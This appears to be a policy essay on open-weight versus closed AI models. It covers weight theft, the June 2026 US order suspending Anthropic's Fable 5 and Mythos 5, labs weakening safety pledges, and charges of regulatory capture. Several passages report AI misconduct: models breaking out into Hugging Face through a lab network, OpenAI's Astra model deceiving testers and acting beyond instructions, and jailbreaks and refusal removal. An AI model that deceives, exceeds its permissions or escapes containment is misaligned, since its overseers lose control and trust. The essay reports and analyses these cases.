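The same flaws could do more harm in a model whose weights are published. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, and that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Downloaded weights include neither the monitors nor the filters. A user who removes an open-weight model's refusals and connects it to the internet recreates the test conditions permanently, and no developer will search the transcripts.

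But outsiders would have learned more with access to the weights. Although Anthropic released the transcript of Mythos 5's run, only people who can run the model can repeat the experiments. Independent researchers could then have challenged the July explanation without waiting for Anthropic to revise it.

Even with open weights, outsiders would have had to hear about the Meta incident first, and open weights don't oblige a company to disclose what happened in its tests. After the incident, a letter published by Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose. Those could apply to both open and closed developers.

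### Theft of the weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets everything an open release would have given them, but defenders don't get access to the weights, and the developer may not know that it has lost control.

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of this kind as of December 2025. In February 2026 Paganini (2026) reported Google's finding that state-backed hacking groups had not breached frontier models. Google had, however, seen a rise in attempts to copy Gemini through its answers, a method called distillation that does not take the model's weights. In one case someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts, according to Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026). Google calls this theft of intellectual property, a description that Ars Technica considers loaded.

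The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because a government that had stolen a model would keep quiet about it. File size doesn't offer much protection either. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte from a single technology provider.

A model that can hack might also copy weights out of the company. Anthropic says that Claude didn't do this in any of the three incidents the company reported in July, and that it runs the kind of tests involved on machines with no access to its sensitive systems. At OpenAI, however, models moved through part of the company's research network on their way to Hugging Face.

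Theft of a model's weights matters most in the first months after a developer trains it. If open models catch up in four to seven months, a thief who takes the weights in the first week gets the whole head start that Glasswing is meant to give defenders, but would gain little by taking them two years later.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was released only to selected security teams. Three days after their release, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times (2026), reprinting a Bloomberg report, adds that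 Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

The order left Americans free to use the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so by midnight it had disabled both models for everyone.

Lutnick and Anthropic gave different reasons for the order. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An essay published by Harvard Law Review argues that the legal basis is odd, since the rule he cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of users. The order covered every foreigner, including, for example, a Canadian nurse using a model to summarise her notes.

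Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the worry to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code. If so, the order took away an ability that people could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government gave outsiders little information to check its account against. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time that officials had published neither the order nor the reason for it.

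Customers lost Fable 5 for 19 days and had to use Anthropic's older models. Security teams lost Mythos 5, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that this stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June the government lifted the controls altogether. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026).

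The model came back with a new filter that Anthropic had trained. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official research.

Whether the order was lawful is unclear. Export-control experts told Reuters that the rules don't cover remote access, which is how customers use a closed model. Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent a letter asking the department for its legal authority, its evidence of military use and its technical evaluation (Representative Liccardo's office, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and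 that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

The government could also restrict a model without issuing an order. Fortune (2026) reported that in late June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners after a request from the administration.

### Recall and dependence

Supporters of restricted access see the June order as proof that a dangerous closed model can be recalled. The order took less than seven hours to reach every user. Nobody could have recalled GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published four days later. R Street, a think tank that called the order "a bad idea applied badly", argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. A downloadable file has none, but a closed model runs on servers, and anyone who can give orders to the server operator can stop it.

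The order is much weaker evidence that recalling the model made anyone safer. If Anthropic is right about the jailbreak, a foreign intelligence service could replace nearly all of what it lost with another model. American security teams also lost a tool they were using to find flaws.

Supporters of open weights see the order as proof that users of closed models depend on decisions they cannot contest. Customers had no warning and no appeal, and even Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Because the government didn't explain its reasons publicly, outsiders couldn't rule out a worse motive. Just Security notes speculation that officials had singled Anthropic out, since the Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February. The two had been fighting over the limits Anthropic wanted on military uses of its models. This doesn't show that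 the dispute caused the order, but a published explanation would have made the suspicion easier to test.

A government that can stop a dangerous closed model in an evening can also stop a harmless one. Better rules could reduce the risk to harmless models while keeping the power to stop dangerous ones. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Such a law could require written reasons, an expiry date and a quick appeal that is also open to customers. Until there is one, a hospital that relies on a closed model needs a second model it can switch to.

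### How far open weights disperse power

A company that was running an open-weight model on its own machines lost nothing on 12 June. But that independence is expensive. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a company would need at least 12 just to hold Kimi K3. Most users would rent the model from a host, and a government can order a host to drop a model, much as one ordered Anthropic to. To cut off all renters, though, the government would have to reach every host, including those abroad, so renters of an open-weight model are still better protected than Anthropic's customers were.

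Training the next model takes far more chips than running the current one, so whoever controls the supply of advanced chips can influence who builds a leading model, open or closed. Amodei has proposed using that power by ending sales of these chips to China.

Publishing a model's weights gives lasting control over that model to people with the hardware to run it, but a few companies decide whether to publish later ones. Most of the companies behind the leading open models are Chinese, and Raschka calculates that the best American open model is about three months further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one.

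American companies use Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and work well. Airbnb has used Alibaba's Qwen, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor has built on Moonshot's Kimi. If this dependence is a security risk, the US government could bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, or it could help build up American open models, as Hedlin proposes.

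Supporters of open weights can correctly reply that nobody in Beijing can switch off a model an American company has already downloaded. The downloaded copy protects the company from a sudden cut-off better than a contract with a closed developer would.

But depending on another developer's open-weight models carries other risks. The developer can train biases into a model, as DeepSeek's users found when they asked about Tiananmen Square, and nobody can rule out subtler biases by reading the weights. If Moonshot and Z.ai stopped releasing weights, American companies could keep running the models they had downloaded, but those models would fall further behind each month, and the companies might have spent years building products around them.

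The two remedies would also affect control differently. If the government barred Chinese models before an equally good American open model existed, many contractors would probably turn to closed American models, which the Commerce Department can apparently shut down overnight. Building up American open models would avoid that, but the government would be helping to publish weights it could never recall.

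## Safety promises that Google and other labs have withdrawn

A government can overrule the developer of a closed model, and the developer can also change its own rules. Many of the limits on how a company builds, sells and uses its models are voluntary promises that it can take back. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all withdrawn or weakened some of these promises since 2018. Whether this supports the case for open weights depends on what each promise covered.

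### "Don't be evil"

Google's motto was "Don't be evil", which Android Authority traces in the company's code of conduct back to 2000. In 2015, Google became part of a new parent company, Alphabet, whose own code left out the motto and told employees to "do the right thing" (Roberts, 2015). Google kept the motto in its separate code.

Google removed the phrase "don't be evil" from the preface of its code of conduct between 21 April and 4 May 2018, according to archived copies. Some news sites reported that the company had dropped its motto altogether, which Search Engine Journal called inaccurate. The word "evil" had appeared four times in the code and now appeared once, in the last line. The version Google last updated in January 2024 still ends by reminding staff not to be evil and to speak up if they see something wrong.

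So Google gave the motto less prominence but didn't withdraw it. The motto is also poor evidence of a broken promise, because it never ruled out any particular product. An engineer who refused to work on military software and a manager who sold it could both believe they were following it.

### The 2018 pledge

Google made more specific promises a few weeks later, under pressure from its staff. It had been developing AI to analyse drone footage for the US military, under a Pentagon programme called Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018 and dozens resigned in May, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018).

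On 7 June Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published seven principles for AI and listed four kinds of AI that the company would not design or deploy. He called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Google would still work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

The list was open to interpretation. Google ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms" without naming the norms. It also ruled out weapons and other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help to injure them. A missile guidance system is clearly covered, but software that spots vehicles in drone footage might not be, even if an officer later uses its output to choose a target. Google nevertheless let its Maven contract lapse.

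### The deletion of 4 February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, presented new principles in a Google post, *Responsible AI*, that didn't mention the old promises.

| What Google ruled out in 2018 | What Hassabis and Manyika wrote in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technology likely to cause overall harm; where there was a material risk of harm, Google would proceed only if the benefits substantially outweighed it | Google will assess whether the benefits of specific work substantially outweigh the potential risks |
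| Weapons, and other technology whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help to injure them | Nothing specific |
| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | Nothing specific |
| Technology whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights | Google's work will stay consistent with those principles |

Hassabis and Manyika said that since 2018 AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology with billions of users, and that governments and international bodies had published common standards that companies could follow. They also cited a global competition for leadership in AI. They believed democracies should lead in AI development, and that companies and governments with democratic values should together build AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security".

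Only the point about competition has much to do with weapons. It implies that authoritarian governments will put AI in their weapons anyway, so a company that refuses to help democratic governments leaves them weaker. That is a serious argument, but Hassabis and Manyika didn't spell it out, and it doesn't explain why Google also dropped its pledge on surveillance. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that when the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to the same post.

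On the same day that it loosened the limits on its own use of AI, Google tightened its Frontier Safety Framework, which covers severe risks from its most capable models. The update added recommendations on where Google most needed to guard against theft of the weights, which would let others copy its models.

### The critics and Google's military work

Three advocacy groups objected within days. The privacy group EPIC pointed out in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) that Google was dropping its own limits just after President Trump had overturned his predecessor's order on AI safety. EPIC wanted Google to honour its earlier commitments. The digital-rights group EFF attributed the change to money from defence contracts. It added that democratic control of an AI system will be little comfort to people the system targets by mistake.

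In *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons*, Human Rights Watch said that it was unclear how far Google had followed the old list, but that employees had at least been able to cite it when they objected to a project. Human Rights Watch slightly overstated the old policy by describing it as a ban on AI whose main purpose is surveillance.

EFF's main example of Google's conduct is Project Nimbus, which supplies cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. EFF cites reports suggesting that Israel uses these tools to target civilians in the occupied Palestinian territories. EFF was already criticising Google over its human rights promises in 2024, while the 2018 list was in force. If the reports are right, the list didn't prevent the kind of harm it seemed to forbid.

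Google has taken on more American military work since the deletion. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and in December it made Google's Gemini the first model on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff. These deals don't show that Google has built a weapon, and the 2018 list would have allowed it to sell the Pentagon office software or help with cybersecurity. But an employee who suspects that a new project goes further can no longer point to a rule against it. Google (2026) reported a year after the deletion that the revised principles still guided its work.

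### OpenAI's mission on its tax returns

OpenAI began as a non-profit, so it has to describe its mission on the tax return it files each year. The description has some legal weight, because the tax authorities can use it to judge whether an organisation still deserves its tax-exempt status. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the filings for 2016 to 2024:

| Tax year | What changed |
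|---|---|
| 2016 | OpenAI wants to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It wants to help the world build safe AI, and to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". |
| 2018 | The sentence about working as part of a larger community and sharing openly is gone. |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity". |
| 2021 | OpenAI no longer wants to help the world build safe AI. It will "develop and responsibly deploy" safe AI itself. |
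| 2022 | OpenAI adds the word "safely", so that its AI "safely benefits humanity". |
| 2024 | One sentence remains: the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. |

The 2024 version of OpenAI's mission statement mentions neither safety nor freedom from the need to make money. All the versions before 2022 mentioned safe AI, and the word "safely" first appeared in 2022, according to the texts listed in Gioino (2026), *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. Gioino also writes that every filing before 2024 contained "safely", which her own list contradicts.

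Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who first noticed that OpenAI had deleted the reference to safety from its mission, sees the change as a sign that the company now puts profit ahead of safety. OpenAI filed the new wording around the time it restructured so that investors could own ordinary shares, leaving its non-profit foundation with a 26% stake. Ebrahim also argues that if the mission doesn't mention safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it".

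OpenAI says that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal", and it still writes about safety when it describes its mission online. The company is right that one line on a tax form isn't its whole safety policy, but the line was one of the few statements of purpose that outsiders could use against it.

The sentence that OpenAI dropped in 2018 bears more directly on open weights, but it promised to share "plans and capabilities" rather than models. OpenAI later kept its leading models closed, though it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025.

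OpenAI has also made one of its safety commitments conditional on its rivals' actions. In April 2025 it updated the framework it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a line in which OpenAI said it "may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A rival's open-weight release could easily meet that condition.

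### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as helping to make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place. If it couldn't do so in time, it would pause development and release. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

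On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse as a firm commitment, but turned several stricter measures into recommendations for the industry.

Anthropic had planned to protect the weights of its more dangerous future models well enough to stop theft by governments, a standard that the research organisation RAND calls Security Level 4. It now only recommends that standard to the industry. This change matters a lot to the case for closed models, because Anthropic keeps its weights private for safety's sake but has weakened its promise to protect them from the most capable thieves.

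Anthropic (2026) said it made the rewrite partly because the old thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, which made if-then rules hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. It also said that the US government had moved slowly on AI safety and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest protections alone. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made little sense to take on such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

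Anthropic competes with the companies it was worried about falling behind, so the change also helps its business. Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, largely accept its reasoning anyway. They think openly dropping a promise is better than keeping one the company wouldn't follow. They also point out that the promise was weaker than it looked, because since 2024 a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Many readers took the promise to be binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

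In return, Anthropic promised to be more open about its decisions. It publishes a list of safety goals that it calls non-binding. Every three to six months, it also publishes a report on the risks from its models, including some it uses only internally, in which it must explain why it decided to go ahead. But Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and it must get outside review only in narrow circumstances.

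In April the company clarified that it "remain[s] free" to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate (Anthropic 2026 logs each revision). This is much weaker than the old statement, since every company is free to pause.

### Models that labs held back anyway

Although labs had withdrawn safety promises, OpenAI held back a model over safety concerns later in 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar". In tests, the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what testers asked it to do without checking back for instructions, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model was meant for ChatGPT and the company's coding tool, Codex (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI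 model after internal safety tests*, 2026), so the decision probably cost OpenAI sales.

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its systems. In August it announced a pause in some model work because Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue. On 30 November, Anthropic changed course and paused the general release of new advanced models.

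OpenAI held back a model, Astra, after deleting "safely" from its mission, and Anthropic paused releases nine months after dropping its promise to do so. These decisions are better evidence of how the companies behave under pressure than the wording of a mission statement on a tax return. But each company decided alone, based on its own tests, and OpenAI confirmed its decision only after The Wall Street Journal reported it. Nothing obliges either company to make the same choice next time. Both were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reasons to look careful and to release products.

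### What broken promises imply about open weights

Someone who favours open weights can turn this record into an argument:

1. When a model stays closed, the public depends on its developer's promises about how the company will use and protect it.
2. Developers can withdraw these promises, and several have.
3. The public therefore can't count on the promises lasting.
4. So developers should publish the weights.

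Google's critics did not reach that conclusion. Human Rights Watch called for enforceable law, and EPIC called for stronger oversight. EFF urged Google to reverse course and left users to decide which company deserved their business. None of the three asked Google to publish its models. Howard's 2023 warning about concentrated power came closer to that conclusion, but it was not mainly about companies withdrawing promises.

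The record supports the argument's premises, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Google had promised to limit what Google itself would build. If it had kept that promise but also published Gemini's weights, any army could have fine-tuned Gemini to pick targets, and Google would have had no way of noticing. Google could have banned military use in the licence, but it would have had little hope of enforcing the ban against a foreign army. When Google first published its principles, Irina Raicu, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, noted that armies can repurpose technology built for something else, and asked what responsibility a developer still has after releasing it (Santa Clara University's *Google CEO* (2018)).

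The argument also depends on the premise that people are safer when everyone has a model than when only an unreliable company and its chosen customers have it. This premise is more plausible for some promises than for others.

The case for open weights looks weak for weapons. If Google alone controls a model that is good at finding targets, a few governments can use it, and Google can still refuse some of them. If the weights are public, every government and militia with enough hardware can use it. Outside researchers could test the published model and might find, for instance, that it often mistakes farm vehicles for military ones. But they couldn't test a version that an army had fine-tuned in secret, and people living under that army's drones would gain nothing from being able to download the original.

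The premise is more plausible for promises about access. If OpenAI had published a model in 2016, when it was promising to share its capabilities, it couldn't have taken the model back by deleting a sentence in 2018, though it could still have kept its next model private.

Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause, which was meant to stop the company from releasing a dangerous model before the safeguards were ready. Publishing the weights would defeat that purpose, so the broken pledge is a good reason to distrust Anthropic but not much of a reason to want its weights online.

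The weaker commitment on theft slightly strengthens the case for open weights, since a stolen model helps the thief and not defenders. But a thief who wants an advantage will keep the copy private, whereas a published model also reaches every criminal who wants it, so the natural remedy for poor security is to improve it.

### Whether binding rules would do better

Defenders of restricted access can accept that voluntary promises are unreliable and conclude that governments should make them compulsory. Human Rights Watch drew this lesson from Google's change, writing that "voluntary guidelines are not a substitute for regulation and enforceable law". Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic can't maintain strict safeguards because its competitors won't adopt them, it should by its own logic campaign harder for rules that bind everyone. Dario Amodei took a step in that direction in July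 when he called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models.

This reasoning is strong for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. A law that imposes the same requirements on every American developer removes most of the reason Anthropic gave for weakening its policy, at least with respect to American competitors. California, New York and the European Union have already begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing severe risks. These developers can no longer drop their policies altogether, but they still decide much of what the policies contain.

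OpenAI also wants common standards, including international ones on when development should slow or stop. It proposes starting with a voluntary effort among the leading labs, "with or without government support". Until governments make those standards law, a company could leave the effort as easily as Google deleted its list.

Law is much less likely to help with the promise that Google actually broke. The US government is a major buyer of military AI, so it has little reason to forbid American companies from selling it. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems built exclusively for military purposes. Governments can also reverse their rules, as President Trump did when he revoked President Biden's order on AI. Someone who wants Google out of the weapons business may get further by persuading its engineers, whose protests led to the 2018 list.

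### How much the wording matters

A sceptic can reply that we learn little about a company's conduct from the wording of its promises. Google's list was in force during much of the work on Project Nimbus, and OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back after weakening their promises. Williams and Freund were less troubled than others by the loss of Anthropic's pledge, partly because they had never expected the company to pause.

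Written promises can change what a company does even if it sometimes breaks them. Google's employees used the 2018 list in arguments with their managers. A clear pledge also makes it embarrassing to release a model without the promised safeguards. Williams and Freund think that breaking Anthropic's old pledge would have drawn heavy public scrutiny and perhaps action by regulators. A company that instead reports a high risk and explains why it is going ahead anyway will probably draw less scrutiny.

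A safety promise is stronger if someone other than the company's managers can enforce it. Anthropic took a small step towards this in April 2026, when it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But Anthropic can also rewrite that rule, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was the fifth version of the policy in less than five months.

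## Labs that changed sides, and the charge of self-interest

Companies have changed both their positions on open weights and their safety promises. Each side now accuses the other of passing off business interest as concern for safety. Supporters of open weights say closed developers exaggerate the danger to get rid of free rivals, while their opponents say companies that sell chips and hosting play it down to win customers. OpenAI and Meta are good test cases for these charges because each argued for openness and later backed away from it.

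### OpenAI's founding promise and GPT-2

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit that would encourage its researchers to publish papers and code and would share any patents with the world. Within a month one of them, Ilya Sutskever, wrote in a private email that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building powerful AI, though sharing everything was still the right strategy for a while "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI published the email in 2024, during a dispute with Elon Musk, another founder. The email makes it less likely that OpenAI invented a reason for secrecy only once it had something to sell, but it also means that the early openness was partly a way to attract staff.

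In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable news stories. The company published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and held back the full one, with 1.5 billion. It feared people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam and phishing. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, while outside partners studied how people might misuse it.

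When OpenAI published the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August. Two graduate students from Brown University had already published their own copy of the full model in August, which cost about $50,000 in computing.

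The fears about GPT-2 may have been exaggerated, the model may have been too weak to interest criminals, or people may have misused it unnoticed. The last part of the delay in releasing it probably prevented very little, since anyone could download the students' copy or a version that wrote almost as convincingly. Criminals later used stronger models for phishing. OpenAI had no product to protect in February 2019, so it had little commercial motive to withhold GPT-2, although critics accused the company of seeking publicity.

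### GPT-4 and the return to open weights

By 2020 OpenAI had a $1 billion investment from Microsoft and a commercial product, GPT-3, which it offered only through an API. It said that sales would pay for its research and that the API made it easier to respond to misuse. In March 2023 it also withheld GPT-4's size, design, training data and training methods, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Sutskever, by then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time and that safety would become more important.

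Safety explains some of this secrecy. A careless developer could use a description of the training methods to build a similar model. A list of data sources seems unlikely to endanger anyone, though it would have helped competitors and authors looking for grounds to sue. When safety and profit favour the same decision, outsiders learn little about which the company cares about more.

OpenAI moved back towards openness under pressure from a competitor. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek published R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source. That August, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, along with a study in which Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model dangerous. The timing suggests a commercial motive, but OpenAI had also delayed the release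 to run more safety tests.

OpenAI signed the letter in defence of open weights on 25 July 2026, a day after it came out, according to Sina's *OpenAI加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至35家* (2026). On 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, published his warning about open-weight models, which linked to GLM-5.3. The two positions are compatible, because the letter acknowledges that open weights carry risks and Brockman didn't ask for a ban. Signing the letter, however, didn't commit OpenAI to publishing anything.

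In October OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a conference in Dublin that for cybersecurity "you want to be on more Western models". Global Times' *OpenAI CFO’s claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026) quotes a Chinese AI expert who attributed her remarks to pressure from cheaper Chinese models and saw too little evidence that Western models are inherently safer. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, so it has an interest too. CAISI found American closed models harder to hijack than GLM-5.2, which gives Friar's advice some support. But the advice would not have helped Hugging Face, whose staff turned to GLM-5.2 because American models refused to help them.

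### Meta's return to open weights

In his best-known case for openness, made in July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that it would keep power from concentrating in a few companies and help people deploy AI more evenly and safely. He also said Meta could afford to publish its Llama models because its business didn't depend on selling access to models. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reported that doubters thought Meta was offering a free model to disrupt a market it had entered late.

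A year later Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". This was less of a reversal than it looked, because he had already said in 2024 that a big enough change in abilities might make a model unsafe to open (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, but it was already planning an open version, according to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Debuts 'Muse Spark', First AI Model Under Alexandr Wang*.

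On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of open models small enough to run on a laptop, and promised the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks (Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026)). Zuckerberg explained the move in an essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that no single AI could serve everyone's values, so safety has to come from a balance of power between many people with capable AI. He says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He expects cybersecurity to benefit in the same way, with everyone's AI helping to repair every system.

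The comparison with lawyers leaves out timing. A judge hears both sides before deciding, but a hacker can attack before defenders have patched their systems. Zuckerberg says there is little precedent to show how likely a biological attack is. He says Meta should change its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear, but it could not then recall weights it had already published.

Zuckerberg doesn't explain in the essay what became of the safety concerns he raised in 2025, saying only that Meta will "resume releasing some open source models" now that its new AI division is up and running. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that Meta may be trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Sunil (2026), in *Meta to release new AI model’s weights*, quotes the analyst Neil Shah, who sees "an insatiable demand for non-Chinese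 open models" that Meta could meet.

Meta published the promised weights on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. In April, its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) had found the closed version's risk acceptable partly because of "deployment safeguards", which Meta can't enforce on copies that other people run. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the open version received extra safety training and met the company's thresholds for release. But users can remove that training, and Meta published the weights before its full evaluation report was ready.

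A popular theory is that AI companies publish weights when they are behind and stop when they are ahead. It fits OpenAI fairly well, and it fits Meta in 2024. It doesn't explain why Meta kept Muse Spark closed for six months while trying to catch up.

### Who gains from what

Shepard (2026) notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that open models could increase Nvidia's chip sales by spreading the use of AI. Closed developers sell access to recover the large cost of building their models, while Chinese companies undercut them with cheaper open ones. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, warned earlier in this debate that developers may lose revenue and have less incentive to invest if customers choose open models over paid access.

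| Company | Main commercial interest in the dispute | What it did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | More organisations buying chips to run models | Promoted the letter |
| Microsoft and Google | Hosting many companies' models; Google also sells access to Gemini | Signed the letter; both offer Muse Spark Open through their cloud services |
| Meta | Developers building on its models; looser rules on distillation and training data | Published weights and asked for looser rules |
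| OpenAI | Paid access to closed models | Signed the letter, then warned about open models |
| Anthropic | Paid access to closed models | Didn't sign; opposed a ban; asked for testing and for limits on chips and distillation |
| Z.ai and Moonshot | Foreign users, some of whom buy subscriptions or licences | Published weights |

Most of these positions are predictable from the company's interests. OpenAI's signature is the hardest to explain that way. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* observed that when OpenAI and Google signed, Anthropic was left to defend a business model that all three still depend on. Google at least earns money from hosting other companies' models. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid Anthropic's unpopularity, or may simply have agreed with the letter.

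A company can also want openness in one place and restriction in another. Zuckerberg opposes limits on foreign open models but wants the United States to keep its chip export controls, which slow Meta's foreign competitors. Moonshot publishes Kimi K3's weights but requires large companies that resell access to negotiate a separate agreement. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open also has commercial limits, though many developers can use the model for free.

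### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests at the public's expense. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made this charge early in the debate. CSET quotes him complaining that some large companies "would prefer not to have to compete with open source" and that lobbyists were using fear of AI to persuade governments to require licences for large models.

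A safety rule can protect big companies from competition without banning their rivals. Suppose every new model had to pass tests that cost $5 million. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it testing one model, while a startup with $20 million would spend 25%. The large developer might welcome the rule if it already ran similar tests. Small companies can therefore be suspicious of a safety measure that large ones support.

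By July 2026 the charge was aimed mainly at Anthropic. David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, wrote that leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". PPC Land summarises reporting by Axios on several plans within the administration to restrict Chinese models. One would have let American companies host those models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped the plans. One source said that leading AI labs or their allies had been pitching officials a ban on open-source models a few times a year.

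In his statement of 27 July, Dario Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever called for such a ban. He opposed one, and conceded that it would shield American AI companies from competition. Outsiders can check the denial against Anthropic's public statements but not against what was said in private meetings. In PPC Land's account, the source quoted by Axios didn't name Anthropic.

Anthropic may oppose a ban and still want other protection. TNW's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026) calls distillation the most commercially charged part of Amodei's position. Anthropic has accused Alibaba's Qwen lab of using 25,000 fake accounts to collect 29 million exchanges with Claude, so action against distillation would directly protect its product. Critics quoted by Axios also find Anthropic an awkward messenger because it paid $1.5 billion to settle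 a lawsuit over pirated books.

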